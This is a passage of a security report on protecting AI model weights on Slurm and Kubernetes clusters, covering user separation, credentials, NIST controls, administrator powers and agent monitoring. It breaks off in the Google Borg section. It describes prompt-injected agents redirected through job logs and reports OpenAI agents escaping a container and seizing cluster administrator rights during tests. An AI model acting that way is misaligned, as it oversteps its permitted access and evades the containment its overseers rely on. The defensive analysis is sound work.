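A site can keep Slurm and change the defaults that expose its users to one another. The supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research laboratory, has done this extensively. Its engineers wanted user separation, meaning settings that stop users of one cluster from seeing or accessing one another's processes, files and network connections.

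The centre's engineers first tried to help users secure their own programs. They offered cryptographic tools for authenticating network connections, but Prout and colleagues recalled in a 2024 talk that very few people adopted them. Making the tools compulsory would have required constant policing, and would not have worked for commercial programs whose code users can't change. So the engineers built the protection into the system.

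### Other people's processes and jobs

The Lincoln Laboratory centre uses a Linux option called hidepid to hide each user's processes from other users. This protected it from a Slurm flaw, CVE-2020-27746, before anyone had announced it. Slurm was exposing a key to a user's graphical display on the command line, but hidepid kept other users from seeing it.

Slurm's PrivateData setting, which is off by default, can hide other users' jobs across the whole cluster. An intruder could use job names and directory paths to find out which project is training the best model and where it saves its checkpoints. Hiding them makes the search harder, but it doesn't protect a directory that the intruder already knows about. Root and Slurm's own account can always see all jobs.

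Some support staff need to know whose program is overloading a machine, so the centre wrote a small tool, seepid, that lets approved staff see other people's processes without making them full administrators.

### Whole nodes and limits on sign-in

Schedulers normally allow several users' jobs on the same node. If one job uses too much memory and crashes the node, every job on it fails. A user can request exclusive use of a node for one job, but this wastes capacity when she has many small jobs. The centre chose a compromise called whole-node allocation. Once a user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs can join it.

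Another user could still reach the node by signing in without going through the scheduler. The centre blocks this with a Slurm module that refuses anyone who has no job running on that node. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a related module that also attaches the session to the user's job, so the job's resource limits apply and Slurm ends the session when the job ends. This second module always admits root.

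Commercial AI clusters may leave this protection off. In a guide last updated in December 2026, CoreWeave warns customers of its Slurm service that they must configure the module themselves. Until they do, any user with a registered SSH key can sign in to any compute node. Even in the setup CoreWeave recommends, a node that cannot find the module skips the check and lets the user in. SchedMD suggests the same arrangement for sites that keep Slurm on shared storage, because otherwise a storage failure could lock everyone out. A developer protecting secret weights might rather risk a lockout than let users in unchecked.

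### Files that their owners cannot open to everyone

Lincoln Laboratory limits how widely users can share their files, mainly by giving each user a private default group with no other members. Root owns the home directories and assigns each one to its user's private group, so users can't open the top level to anyone else. To share files, they need a project group that staff have approved. One or more "data stewards", usually the project's leaders, decide who joins it.

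The centre enforces these limits with patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux already has a setting, umask, that removes access rights from new files, but users can change it or restore the rights later. The centre's stricter version, smask, stops ordinary users from ever giving access to people outside a file's group. The patches also stop them from sharing a file with a group they don't belong to. Lustre did not fully enforce smask at first, so the centre contributed a fix, which became part of version 2.7.0.

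Some leaks remain between users on the same node. Programs put temporary files in directories where all users can write, and although smask protects the contents, other users can still see the file names. Programs can also communicate through a type of Linux socket that has no file and therefore no file permissions. Both leaks matter mainly on login nodes and other shared machines.

A deliberate exception could do more damage. Support staff can use a tool called smask_relax to make datasets, software and AI models readable by every user. This is convenient for a public model, but on a frontier developer's cluster it could expose secret weights to everyone with an account.

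### How the user-based firewall works

An ordinary firewall decides which connections to allow by machine address and port number. This is of little use on a batch cluster, where the scheduler can place anyone's program on any node and users choose their own ports. Lincoln Laboratory's firewall instead checks who owns the programs at both ends:

1. A program on one node tries to connect to a program on another. Linux on the receiving node holds the first packet and passes it to the firewall service.
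2. The service looks up the user and groups of the listening program, and queries the other node for those of the connecting program.
3. It compares the two sets of details with its rules and accepts or drops the packet.
4. If it accepts the packet, Linux remembers the connection and lets later packets through without repeating the check.

Prout and colleagues gave four conditions in 2016, any one of which is enough for a connection:

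- The same user owns both programs.
- The connecting user belongs to the listening program's primary group.
- The listening program uses a port below 1024, which Linux normally reserves for root.
- One of the two users is on a list of exemptions, intended for system services.

The first two conditions apply to researchers' own programs, and the others keep system services working. The second condition is safe because a program normally runs with its owner's private group as its primary group, and nobody else belongs to that group. To let colleagues connect to her program, a researcher switches her session to their project group with a standard Linux command before starting the program. Slurm applies that group to her job, and every member of the project can then connect.

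The engineers measured how much the firewall slowed traffic on a 10-gigabit network. Large transfers did not take noticeably longer, because the firewall checks only the start of each connection. Opening thousands of short connections took about 90 per cent longer with up to seven parallel threads, and the delay grew sharply with eight or more. A small library that registers connections in advance reduced the extra time to about 35 per cent for up to five threads.

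A training job that keeps its connections open would probably lose little speed while running. When it starts or restarts, however, thousands of nodes may open connections at once. By default, Linux lets only 1,024 packets queue for the firewall's decision and drops any that arrive while that queue is full. Programs can retry, but a large job might take noticeably longer to start.

The firewall also can't block some connections on the fast network between nodes. Training nodes exchange much of their data by reading and writing one another's memory directly, a method called remote direct memory access (RDMA). Most programs set up RDMA over an ordinary connection, which the firewall can block. But a program can bypass the firewall by using the connection manager built into InfiniBand, a common type of fast network.

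Virtual networks enforced by the network hardware can close this gap. Haus explains that on HPE's Slingshot network, a privileged service on each node controls which users may use RDMA and on which virtual networks. A Slurm plugin can do this. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for Kubernetes, so a developer can get this isolation with either system.

### Web applications, GPUs and containers

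Researchers often run web applications inside their jobs, such as Jupyter notebooks for writing code or TensorBoard for following a training run. They traditionally set up their own SSH tunnel to open one in a browser, which is easy to get wrong. A mistake can be serious because a notebook runs code with its owner's rights. Lincoln Laboratory's web portal requires users to sign in, then applies the firewall's rules to the connection between the portal and the compute node. A colleague can open the notebook only if its owner has shared it with a project group.

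GPUs keep no record of who owns the data in their memory, so the centre gives each GPU to one user at a time and hides it from everyone else. After each job, a script clears the memory using the manufacturer's procedure. Whole-node allocation and the sign-in limits make it unnecessary to hide the GPUs, but their memory still has to be cleared, or the next user of the node could find leftover data.

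Containers package a program with the libraries it needs. Docker, a widely used container system, assumes that the person running a container has administrator rights, which the centre does not give ordinary users. The centre chose Apptainer, which runs containers without those rights, and the centre's other measures for separating users still apply inside the containers. Users have to build their containers on their own computers. The remaining problem is old software. People copy containers into shared directories and forget about them, so any security flaws in them stay unfixed.

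### What changes when one run fills most of the cluster?

These measures were designed for clusters where many users run many jobs. A frontier training run may occupy most of a cluster for weeks, leaving other researchers to share the login nodes and a few compute nodes. Some of the measures matter much less in that case.

| Measure | Gain for the large run |
|---|---|
| Hidden processes and jobs | Small: conceals commands and checkpoint paths from other users |
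| Whole-node allocation | Almost none on the run's own nodes, but separates evaluation jobs elsewhere |
| Sign-in limits | Large: keep other users off the nodes that hold the weights in memory |
| File restrictions | Large: prevent an owner from opening a checkpoint to the whole cluster |
| User-based firewall | Moderate: blocks other users' ordinary connections to the training program |
| Web portal | Moderate: protects notebooks whose owners can read checkpoints |
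| GPU clearing | None on nodes still in the run, but removes weights from nodes that leave it |
| Containers without administrator rights | Small: avoid giving users root |

Clearing GPU memory matters more than it may appear from the table, because large runs regularly replace faulty nodes. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, each of the 64 nodes holds about 31 GB of weights. A crashed node may be unable to run its clean-up script, so the developer would need to clear it before giving it to anyone else.

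The largest gain is in shared storage, which holds complete checkpoints. Suppose an evaluation team copies a checkpoint and one member tries to make the directory readable by all 500 people on the cluster. With smask, she can share it only with a project group she belongs to. The developer must still keep those groups small, since a group containing all researchers would undo most of the benefit.

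### Which barriers become stronger?

Separation helps most against an intruder with a stolen account outside the model's group, who could otherwise look for a badly protected evaluation copy or sign in to a node where the model was training. Lincoln Laboratory's settings make both much harder. They also limit what an intruder can learn by watching other users and stop most attempts to connect to other users' programs.

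User separation puts almost no new obstacles in the way of a dishonest researcher in the model's group, or an intruder using her account. The file restrictions still let her copy the checkpoints to her own directory. They would stop her from using shared storage to pass the files to an accomplice outside the group, but not from sending them out of the cluster herself, because user separation doesn't strengthen the network edge.

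AI agents raise a similar problem. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a researcher asks to diagnose a failed job. Malicious text in the job's log redirects the agent to another project's files. The researcher is allowed to read those files too, so the operating system treats the agent's access as legitimate. Li proposes limiting an agent to the resources its current task needs, but does not test this or measure how often such attacks succeed.

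Separating users may still make these attacks less common, because outsiders who can't write to a project's files have fewer ways to plant instructions where its agents will read them. Colleagues in the same project group can still plant instructions, as can anyone who controls outside software or documents that the agents use.

### Do users lose collaboration and speed?

Researchers might object that these measures make it harder to work together. At Lincoln Laboratory, staff create each project group and list its members. Prout and colleagues admit that some users may find this bureaucratic, but regard it as a chance to teach people about licences and the rules for handling data. That argument may persuade users at a defence laboratory more readily than researchers at a company racing its competitors.

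In the centre's experience, users can still share files and services within a project. The firewall let staff introduce outside software faster because they no longer had to add security to each program. When two users accidentally choose the same port number, their programs can't corrupt each other's data by connecting to each other. Users also see a shorter list of jobs because it contains only their own. These are the judgements of the people who built the system, not measurements of how much time users gained or lost.

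There is stronger, though narrower, evidence that managing whole nodes can make a scheduler much faster. *Node-Based Job Scheduling for Large Scale Simulations of Short Running Jobs* (Byun, Arcand and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of giving Slurm many short tasks. Each processor core had 240 seconds of work. On 512 nodes, a job took a median of 2,768 seconds when Slurm handled each core's tasks separately, but 312 seconds when it combined all the tasks on a node into one bundle.

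This test does not measure the capacity lost when one user occupies a node without filling it. Prout and colleagues accept that a cluster can complete more work when users share nodes. The loss should be small for a large training run, which fills its nodes anyway, and larger for researchers who each need a single GPU on an eight-GPU server.

The laboratory's system is also far smaller than a frontier cluster. In 2021 it had recently added 225 nodes with two GPUs each, whereas Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Settings such as hidepid should work equally well on a frontier cluster, because each node applies them independently. The firewall's effect on a job with thousands of nodes is much less certain.

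### Everything depends on the kernel and root

Each node's kernel hides users' processes from one another and enforces smask, so anyone who controls the kernel can turn these protections off. An attacker with root on a node can also defeat the firewall. Its services accept identity information only from ports reserved for root, and the attacker can use such a port to claim that any user owns a program. These measures do not strengthen any barrier against root on a node or against a cluster administrator, and a kernel flaw can give an ordinary user root.

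Several such flaws became public in 2026. In April, OSG (2026), an American network of research computing sites, warned its members about Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux kernels built since 2017 that let an ordinary user easily become root. Working attack code was already public. EGI (2026) gave European sites until 13 May to install a fix, apply a workaround or disable the affected services, and warned that it might suspend sites that did none of these.

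Operators had to choose between security and access. Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026) reports that Norway restricted sign-in to its national supercomputers and had three of them patched and running again by that evening. At the Swiss university EPFL, SCITAS's *Security Incident* (2026) reports that staff disabled all login machines while jobs continued on the compute nodes. In May, the Hamburg University of Technology shut down its cluster because of the third serious flaw of this kind in three weeks, according to TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026). In such an emergency, a site that uses smask must also add its own patches to the repaired kernel.

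Extra checks inside the kernel can stop some attempts to gain root. *DenyRoot* (Holanda Rusu, 2026) describes a tool from the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS that checks each attempt by a process to change its user identity and refuses those the centre's policy does not allow, including attempts to become another ordinary user. The tool slows programs by less than 0.25 per cent. It can't stop an attacker who runs code inside the kernel, because that attacker could change the kernel's records directly or disable the tool.

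Even quick patching leaves a cluster exposed for a time. In October 2026, six more Linux flaws became public, including one with a working root exploit and no fix yet merged into the kernel (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). Until a fix arrives, an operator can apply a workaround, if there is one, or keep ordinary users off the cluster.

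## Can a batch scheduler be hardened against stolen credentials and dishonest administrators?

User separation works only if users control their own accounts and administrators are honest. Better sign-in systems can do a lot to protect accounts. Dishonest administrators are harder to guard against because they run the software that enforces the separation.

### Signing in to Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol, gives users short-lived credentials. Alam, Woods and colleagues built the system in less than six months and describe it in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024). It has 5,448 GPUs, schedules jobs with Slurm, and serves university researchers and the British government's AI Safety Institute. Its design follows the principle of zero trust, which means that the system checks the identity and permissions behind every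 connection, even one from inside the network.

A researcher joins when a project leader invites her by email. She registers through MyAccessID, a European service that lets people use their own university's sign-in elsewhere, and gets a separate Linux account for each of her projects. To run a job, she goes through these steps:

1. She starts a small program on her laptop, which takes her public SSH key and opens a sign-in page in her browser.
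2. A service known as an identity broker confirms who she is with her university. It also asks the project portal whether she still has access. Signing in requires more than one factor.
3. Another service signs her public key. The resulting certificate lists her project accounts and is valid only for a short time.
4. She connects to a login node through a locked-down relay machine, because the login nodes accept no direct connections from the internet.
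5. She submits her job to Slurm, as she would on any other cluster.

These steps would have hindered the intruders of 2020, who moved between centres using SSH keys that stayed valid until someone removed them. A key copied from a researcher's files is useless on Isambard-AI once its certificate expires, and the researcher can no longer sign in if she leaves her university. People outside the Isambard team can also cut off a suspicious user, or shut down the relay entirely, without waiting for the team.

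### What a thief could still do

A thief who controls the researcher's laptop can wait until she signs in and then use her certificate. Until the certificate expires, the thief can open any file she can and submit jobs in her name. It covers all her active projects, so her separate project accounts do not confine the thief. The accounts are more useful against a hijacked AI agent that runs under one of them, because the agent can't read the other projects' private files.

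The certificate's expiry prevents new connections but probably doesn't stop jobs already in the queue. Slurm runs jobs without the user being connected, so a thief with a few minutes of access could queue a program that starts days later. If the researcher were allowed to read a frontier checkpoint, the program could read it too.

Isambard-AI also relies on other institutions to identify their staff correctly. The federation behind MyAccessID connects more than 8,000 identity and service providers but has weak controls over how carefully members check identities, which Alam and colleagues consider one of its main challenges. A frontier developer can avoid this problem by issuing all the identities itself.

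Isambard-AI has about 20 administrators, all from one institution. They sign in with hardware keys through a separate identity service and reach the management systems over a separate private network. Their roles expire, and no account has root on every service. These controls would make an administrator's access hard to steal and limit what a thief could do with a single stolen role. But a dishonest administrator with a legitimate role passes all these checks, and the procedure Alam and colleagues describe for privileged operations does not involve a second person.

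The design was also less complete inside the supercomputer than at the point of entry. In 2024 the team was still working on encryption and tenant separation within the machine.

### The NIST overlay for supercomputers

The Bristol team based its layout on the four zones in NIST's SP 800-223. NIST has since published more specific requirements for these zones in its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234), which became final on 4 May 2026. An overlay adapts a general list of security requirements, which NIST calls controls, to one type of system. This one starts from the moderate baseline, the middle of three standard sets of controls.

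The public draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) contains the 287 controls of the moderate baseline and one on simultaneous sessions. It adapts 60 of these 288 controls to supercomputers. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) uses the same baseline and also adapts 60 controls. The details below come from the draft.

The draft allows only administrators into the management zone, through an approved route that doesn't overlap with the users' routes. Administrators with root should use separate ordinary accounts for their own computing, but the draft leaves this to policy, so it depends on their compliance. The draft also lets them run maintenance jobs as root through the scheduler. This is a convenient way to upgrade thousands of nodes, but it may let whoever controls the scheduler run programs as root on all of them.

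The draft's advice on logging reflects the large volume of records that parallel jobs produce. Sites may log less to protect performance, although the draft warns that cutting records of privileged actions may be especially risky. It gives the management zone the highest priority, then the access zone, with storage and compute nodes last. That order makes sense for detecting an attempt to take over the cluster, but it is less suitable for detecting a researcher who copies a checkpoint, because evidence of the copying would be in the storage and computing zones.

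The draft makes its largest concession to users in how it handles sessions. It requires multi-factor authentication at the entrance, but lets people move between nodes without repeating it as long as they keep the same identity. Asking users to sign in again can interrupt debugging or a long file transfer, so sites often set no time limit. The draft suggests locking the screen of the user's own computer instead, which stops a passer-by from using an open session but doesn't protect against malicious software on that computer.

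### Was a moderate baseline meant for these attackers?

The overlay may not be enough to protect model weights, even though NIST lists safeguarding AI models among the reasons to secure supercomputers. Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline because it applies to a wide range of systems, and they expect operators with greater needs to add to it. For example, they suggest that a cluster with several tenants may need its own overlay.

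The draft overlay's clearest gap is in protection against insiders. NIST's full catalogue includes controls for dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action, but none of them is among the draft's 288 controls. RAND asks for such approvals from SL3 upwards. A site could therefore follow the draft completely and still fall short of SL3, and of the higher levels meant for state attackers. The overlay is a reasonable starting point for a developer, but complying with it would give little assurance that the weights are safe from an administrator.

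### What has changed in Slurm?

Slurm 25.05, released in May 2025, added an option, off by default, to encrypt all of the scheduler's own traffic (Auble and Wickberg, 2025, *Slurm Community Birds-of-a-Feather SC'25*). The controller and the accounting daemon each need their own certificate and private key (SchedMD, *TLS*). Node daemons can use fixed certificates or obtain and renew them automatically.

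Encrypting Slurm's messages keeps someone who taps the internal network from reading them. Slurm still identifies users through a separate system, which relies on a key that all hosts share. The encryption covers only Slurm's messages, not the data that training programs exchange over the fast network.

Early users had some trouble with the new encryption option. Garey announced in *Slurm versions 25.05.1 and 24.11.6 are now available* that the first maintenance release fixed "many issues" with the certificate manager. In September 2025, Shamov, at the University of Manitoba, reported in *How to make TLS and PMIx v4 work together?* that parallel jobs on several nodes failed after the site turned encryption on, but worked when launched in a different way. A developer should test encryption at full scale before relying on it during a long run.

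Slurm can also identify users with tokens that expire after 30 minutes by default. These resemble Isambard-AI's short-lived certificates, but they do not constrain administrators. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* says that root and Slurm's own account can create a token for any user. The controller logs each new token, according to SchedMD's *JWT token questions*, but a dishonest administrator may control the machine that holds the log.

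Some newer Slurm features create extra work for defenders. Since version 25.11, the controller has published statistics for monitoring tools by default. Authentication for them became an option only in version 26.05, according to Jacobsen's *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (2026). Sites can avoid the problem by turning off the controller's web functions with a setting that SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* describe.

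Slurm has lesser administrative roles, which should let a site give staff only some powers. The boundaries between these roles have failed twice in recent years. The May 2025 flaw let project coordinators promote users to administrator, and one of the flaws Wickberg announced in September 2026 let operators, who rank below administrators, alter administrators' accounts. Sites can install the fixes, but these failures are a reason not to make the roles the only barrier around the weights.

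SchedMD's *Slurm release candidate version 26.05.0rc1 is available for testing* lists no new limits on full administrators among the highlights of version 26.05. Jacobsen's early ideas for version 26.11 don't include any either, but he presented them in April 2026, before the plans were settled, so the version due that November may differ.

### Could a second person approve each job?

A developer that wants two people to approve any job that uses the weights has to build most of the mechanism itself, though Slurm provides some of the parts. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* explains that a plugin in the controller can inspect each request, record it and change its parameters. Slurm can also hold a job in the queue, and according to an old change note by Jette, one of Slurm's original developers, only an administrator can release a job that an administrator has held.

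In one possible design, the plugin detects requests for the nodes that may load weights, and a separate approval service holds those jobs. A colleague reviews each request and confirms it with a hardware key. The service checks that the colleague did not submit the job, then releases the job.

For this to work, the developer would first have to run approved jobs under a separate account and remove the researcher's own permission to read the checkpoint. Otherwise, she could copy it from a login node without submitting a job. The developer would also have to prevent her from changing the program after her colleague has reviewed it. A Slurm script often starts programs from shared storage, and its author could replace one of them while the job waits in the queue. The approval would therefore have to cover a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole packaged program, and the node would have to check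 that fingerprint before starting the program.

The number of jobs also makes human review difficult. ByteDance's platform had to divide up checkpoints for evaluation about 109 times a day. If a colleague spent five minutes on each case, reviews would take nine hours a day, and reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them. It would be better to review each standard evaluation program once and let it run automatically on new checkpoints, so that people review only new code and unusual requests.

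Dual authorisation of this kind constrains researchers much more than administrators. An administrator could release a held job, disable the plugin or avoid the check by acting as someone else. *sbatch --uid option and slurmrestd equivalent* (van der Vlies, 2023) mentions a Slurm option that lets root submit jobs as another user. The approval service would need administrator rights to release jobs, so an attacker who took it over could approve any job. To bind administrators, the second person would have to control something administrators cannot access, such as a decryption key held outside the cluster.

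### Logs that administrators cannot alter

Records of what administrators have done are easier to protect, because the cluster can send them to machines that other people run. Isambard-AI sends its logs to a security zone in a separate cloud account. The university's central IT staff, not the Isambard team, manage the programs that forward logs from the relay and login nodes. An outside company, NCC Group, monitors for threats around the clock. An administrator who wanted to erase the logs would need access to that zone or help from someone who has it.

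Slurm has become better at supplying such records. Since version 25.05, it can send a job's details to an outside system when the job starts as well as when it ends. Newer versions also give each run of a job an identifier that Slurm never reuses, which helps investigators distinguish the runs of a restarted job that share one job number. Commercial services are adding similar features. AWS (2026) announced in April that its managed Slurm service now has scheduler audit logs and can send the accounting daemon's logs to Amazon's separate storage and logging services.

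Sending logs to another machine protects only the records already sent. Someone with root can stop the forwarding program or make it send false entries. A sudden gap in the records is suspicious, but that helps only if someone notices it quickly. Guo and colleagues stress this risk for nodes without disks, which cannot store records while the central logging service is down. An attacker who interrupted that service might then act on those nodes without leaving a trace.

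Scheduler logs record which jobs ran but not which files those jobs read. To detect someone copying a checkpoint, the developer would also need records from the storage servers and the network edge. Since even complete records can't undo a theft, the developer has to stop the copying before it finishes. The risk of being caught may still deter a dishonest employee, but probably not one whose family a foreign state has threatened.

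### Checking what AI agents do

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA proposed a way to catch AI agents that misuse a legitimate account. They use "attestation" to mean evidence that an agent's behaviour stays within its task, whereas the term usually means cryptographic proof of which hardware and software a machine is running. Their main concern is an agent that reads malicious instructions in a shared file and sends data out through its encrypted connection to a language model.

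The AEGIS system gives each agent a signed profile, tied to its Slurm job, that lists the files and network addresses the agent may use, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. A monitor inside each node's Linux kernel records relevant actions and sends signed evidence to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile and also checks for agents that pass data to one another through shared files. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

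The researchers tested the working system on one node with 256 processor cores. It detected four types of attack in all three trials of each, with a median delay of about half a second. Most of that delay came from the one-second reporting interval, because the attacks began halfway through it. The verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of the processor's capacity. In simulations, the overhead rose to about 4 per cent with 500 agents.

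Li and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against four simpler defences. Three caught two attacks each, and the fourth caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. These results are promising for a prototype, but the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, and 42 actions are far too few to estimate how often false alarms would interrupt a busy cluster.

The size of a frontier model would help a system like this. At 10 gigabits per second, an agent could send about 625 MB in half a second, which is about 1/800 of a trillion-weight model compressed to half a terabyte. Suspending the job would take more time, but the theft would still be far from complete. But a password or a short description of a secret training method could easily get out before anyone reacted.

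AEGIS would do less against a dishonest researcher. Users can write their agents' profiles, so unless the site reviewed them, she could write one that permits the theft. She could also copy the checkpoint without using an agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an overly permissive profile leaves a gap, and they recommend human review where security matters most.

The researchers state that the system also depends on an uncompromised kernel, monitor and scheduler. It offers no protection against someone with root on the node, who could tamper with the evidence before the verifier receives it. The enforcement service is another target, because it controls Slurm and anyone who takes it over can stop other people's jobs.

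### Powers that no setting removes

A developer could combine Isambard-AI's sign-in system with approvals, outside logs and monitoring of agents. This would make a stolen account much harder to use, and a dishonest researcher could no longer act alone if the approval system worked. Administrators would keep several powers as long as Slurm worked in its usual way.

| Power | Administrator of the controller | Root on a compute node |
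|---|---|---|
| Acting as another user | Can submit jobs or create tokens in anyone's name | Can switch to any user's account on the node, or forge credentials with the shared key |
| Reading weights in use | Can start a program on the nodes that hold them | Can read the node's memory directly |
| Avoiding job approval | Can release held jobs or remove the check | Can start programs without Slurm |
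| Hiding later actions | Can stop or falsify the controller's records | Can stop or falsify the node's records |

Dividing controller and node administration between two teams is less effective than it sounds, because either team may be able to gain much of the other's power. The controller's administrators can start programs on the nodes, because the node daemons carry out the controller's instructions. The nodes' administrators hold the shared key, so they can send the controller requests in someone else's name. Either team would have to act outside its normal duties to do this, and outside monitoring might detect it.

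The developer can still limit how often anyone holds these powers. Administrators could work without standing root access, making routine changes through reviewed code and asking a colleague to approve temporary access when something breaks. Anthropic planned a similar procedure for access to its weights. The approval system would have to run on machines that the cluster's administrators do not control, because otherwise they could approve their own requests.

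Emergency patches are difficult to reconcile with RAND's SL4, which calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to code that handles weights take effect. A site may need to patch a new Linux flaw on thousands of nodes within hours. The developer could pause the run during the delay, which would be very expensive, or keep an emergency route that skips it. That route would give a dishonest administrator a reason to declare an emergency.

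## Would replacing the scheduler solve the problem?

A developer that finds Slurm's administrators too powerful could change schedulers. The main alternative is Kubernetes, which some frontier developers already use for training. Two of its features matter for protecting weights, because it can refuse to start a program and can give a program its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. Neither feature protects a checkpoint until the developer configures it to.

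### How a request reaches the cluster

On Kubernetes a researcher may not need a Linux account on the cluster. She describes what she wants to run in a file and sends it to the API server, the central service through which people and software control the cluster. Her program will run in a pod, a group of one or more containers on the same node. Kubernetes' *Security*, part of the project's official documentation, explains how the server handles her request:

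1. It confirms who she is, for example from a certificate or a token.
2. It checks whether she may take this action. Permissions usually come from roles. A role might let her start pods in one namespace (a named section of the cluster) and do nothing elsewhere.
3. Programs called admission controllers examine the contents of the request. They can change it or reject it, and a single rejection stops it.
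4. The server checks that the request is well formed and stores it. Kubernetes can then start the pod.

Slurm can also reject jobs through plugins, but a Slurm script often gives little sign of which files its program will open. A Kubernetes pod's description names the container image, the identity the pod will use and the storage it will mount, so an admission policy can check all three. For example, it could refuse any pod that mounts the checkpoint storage unless the pod uses an approved image.

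The larger change is the identity a job runs under. A Slurm job has the rights of the researcher who submitted it, whereas a Kubernetes pod runs under a service account, an identity for software. Kubernetes gives the pod a token that expires and renews automatically. A developer could let an evaluation program's service account read the checkpoints without giving access to the researchers who use its results.

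### What a move leaves unchanged

This separation fails if researchers can create pods in the namespace where programs read the weights. Anyone who may create pods in a namespace can run one under any service account there and mount the namespace's storage and secrets (passwords and keys), so a researcher with no direct access to a checkpoint could start a pod that copies it. The documentation warns that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak". The developer would have to put programs that read weights in a separate namespace where researchers can't create pods. If researchers need to run their own code on the weights, they can copy the weights as easily as on Slurm.

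Containers also share the kernel of the node they run on. An attacker who breaks out of one through a kernel flaw can reach every process and file on that node. Kubernetes can run pods in virtual machines, each with its own kernel, or keep different teams on different nodes. Separate nodes limit what an attacker finds after breaking out, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, a skilled attacker might still use the permissions of the Kubernetes agent or other pods on that node to reach other nodes.

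A compromised node should still be less useful on Kubernetes than on Slurm, where the shared key lets an attacker impersonate anyone on the cluster. Each Kubernetes node has its own identity, and since version 1.33 the default settings also stop a node from requesting service account tokens for services that its own pods don't use. But an attacker with root on the node could take the tokens of the pods running there, so the security gain depends on which pods share the node.

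Replacing the scheduler leaves cluster administrators about as powerful as before. Members of one built-in group bypass every permission check, even if their roles are removed. Several narrower rights are almost as dangerous. Someone with the right to impersonate others can act as any user, and someone who controls the admission checks can read everything submitted to them or weaken the rules. People with a certain right over nodes can avoid the checks altogether and run commands in any pod on those nodes without leaving a record in the audit log. A developer can limit these rights to very few people, but someone needs enough access to repair the cluster.

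### Open by default

A newly installed Kubernetes cluster has several security gaps. The Kubernetes documentation says there is often "some level of trust" between teams that share a cluster, which is close to the cooperative-user model. However, it also calls access rules and network policies essential.

| Default or common starting point | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|
| Any pod can connect to any other, without encryption | Network policies that deny connections by default, and software that enforces them |
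| The cluster's database stores secrets unencrypted | Encryption of the stored secrets |
| Every pod receives a service account's credentials | A setting that withholds them from pods that don't need them |
| Pods may ask for wide powers over their node | A stricter security level for each namespace |

Some of these measures can fail without warning. Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network software can't enforce it, in which case the policy does nothing. Anyone with permission to edit a namespace's labels can also lower its security level.

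Kubernetes' network policies also leave a gap in the fast network that training depends on. Haus explains that they cover ordinary internet-style traffic but not direct memory access between nodes. To isolate that traffic on Isambard-AI, the team had to modify the network driver and two software libraries. In a basic test of this isolation, a third container failed to listen in on two others.

However, jobs that used the fast network had to run at the most permissive of Kubernetes' three security levels because they needed files from the node. The team acknowledges that this exposes a large area to attack and undermines the isolation. A frontier training run needs the fast network more than almost any other job, so a developer could give the widest privileges to the pods that hold the weights.

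### OpenAI's research clusters, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) shows how one frontier developer filled these gaps. It describes the company's training supercomputers as of June 2024, so it is dated, but it covers the protection of weights in unusual detail.

OpenAI ran Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Roles limited what each research workload could do, and admission policies restricted the privileges and network access of containers. Network rules blocked outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. Some riskier tasks ran under gVisor, software that puts an extra layer between a container and the node's kernel.

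People obtained access through AccessManager, a service that OpenAI built. A researcher requested a role, and the policy for that role determined who had to approve it. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from several people and ended after a set time unless the researcher renewed it. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest narrower roles than the broad ones people tended to request, but humans still made the decisions. Changes to the code that configured the infrastructure also needed several approvals.

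These measures would have made a randomly stolen account much less useful, since most accounts would have had no current access to weights. A dishonest researcher with a plausible reason could still have obtained approval and read the weights until her access expired, with only the limits on outgoing traffic and OpenAI's undisclosed monitoring to stop her. OpenAI also allowed exceptions for research that needed them, if other controls compensated. It did not say how many exceptions it made or how many people could reach the weights.

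Much of this protection came from outside Kubernetes. Azure provided the sign-in system and the storage, and AccessManager was OpenAI's own service. A developer could build similar approvals around a Slurm cluster's storage, much as Isambard-AI combined Slurm with short-lived credentials.

OpenAI has since had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI reported that its own agents escaped from a container during security tests in July 2026 and later gained administrator rights over one of its Kubernetes clusters. The agents were trying to complete the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 2024 controls applied to that cluster, and the tests used models skilled at hacking with some safeguards turned off. The incident still shows that an attacker who starts in one container can take over a whole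 Kubernetes cluster, even at a company with years of experience with the software.

OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company now requires stronger isolation for workloads that run model-written code. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. The technical report adds that high-risk code must run in virtual machines, and that separate layers around the virtual machine and the cluster restrict its network access. OpenAI designed the new arrangement assuming that an attacker may take over a program, a supporting service or a node.

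OpenAI thus kept Kubernetes but stopped relying on containers to isolate dangerous code. This is stronger evidence of what Kubernetes can't do alone than a list of its features, because the company had an incentive to present its earlier security favorably.

### How Google checks code before it reaches data

Google's internal cluster manager, Borg, comes closest to a scheduler built with insiders in mind. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check that applies to all services on Borg. Its purpose is to stop an employee acting alone, or someone with a stolen employee account, from reaching user data. It works in five steps:

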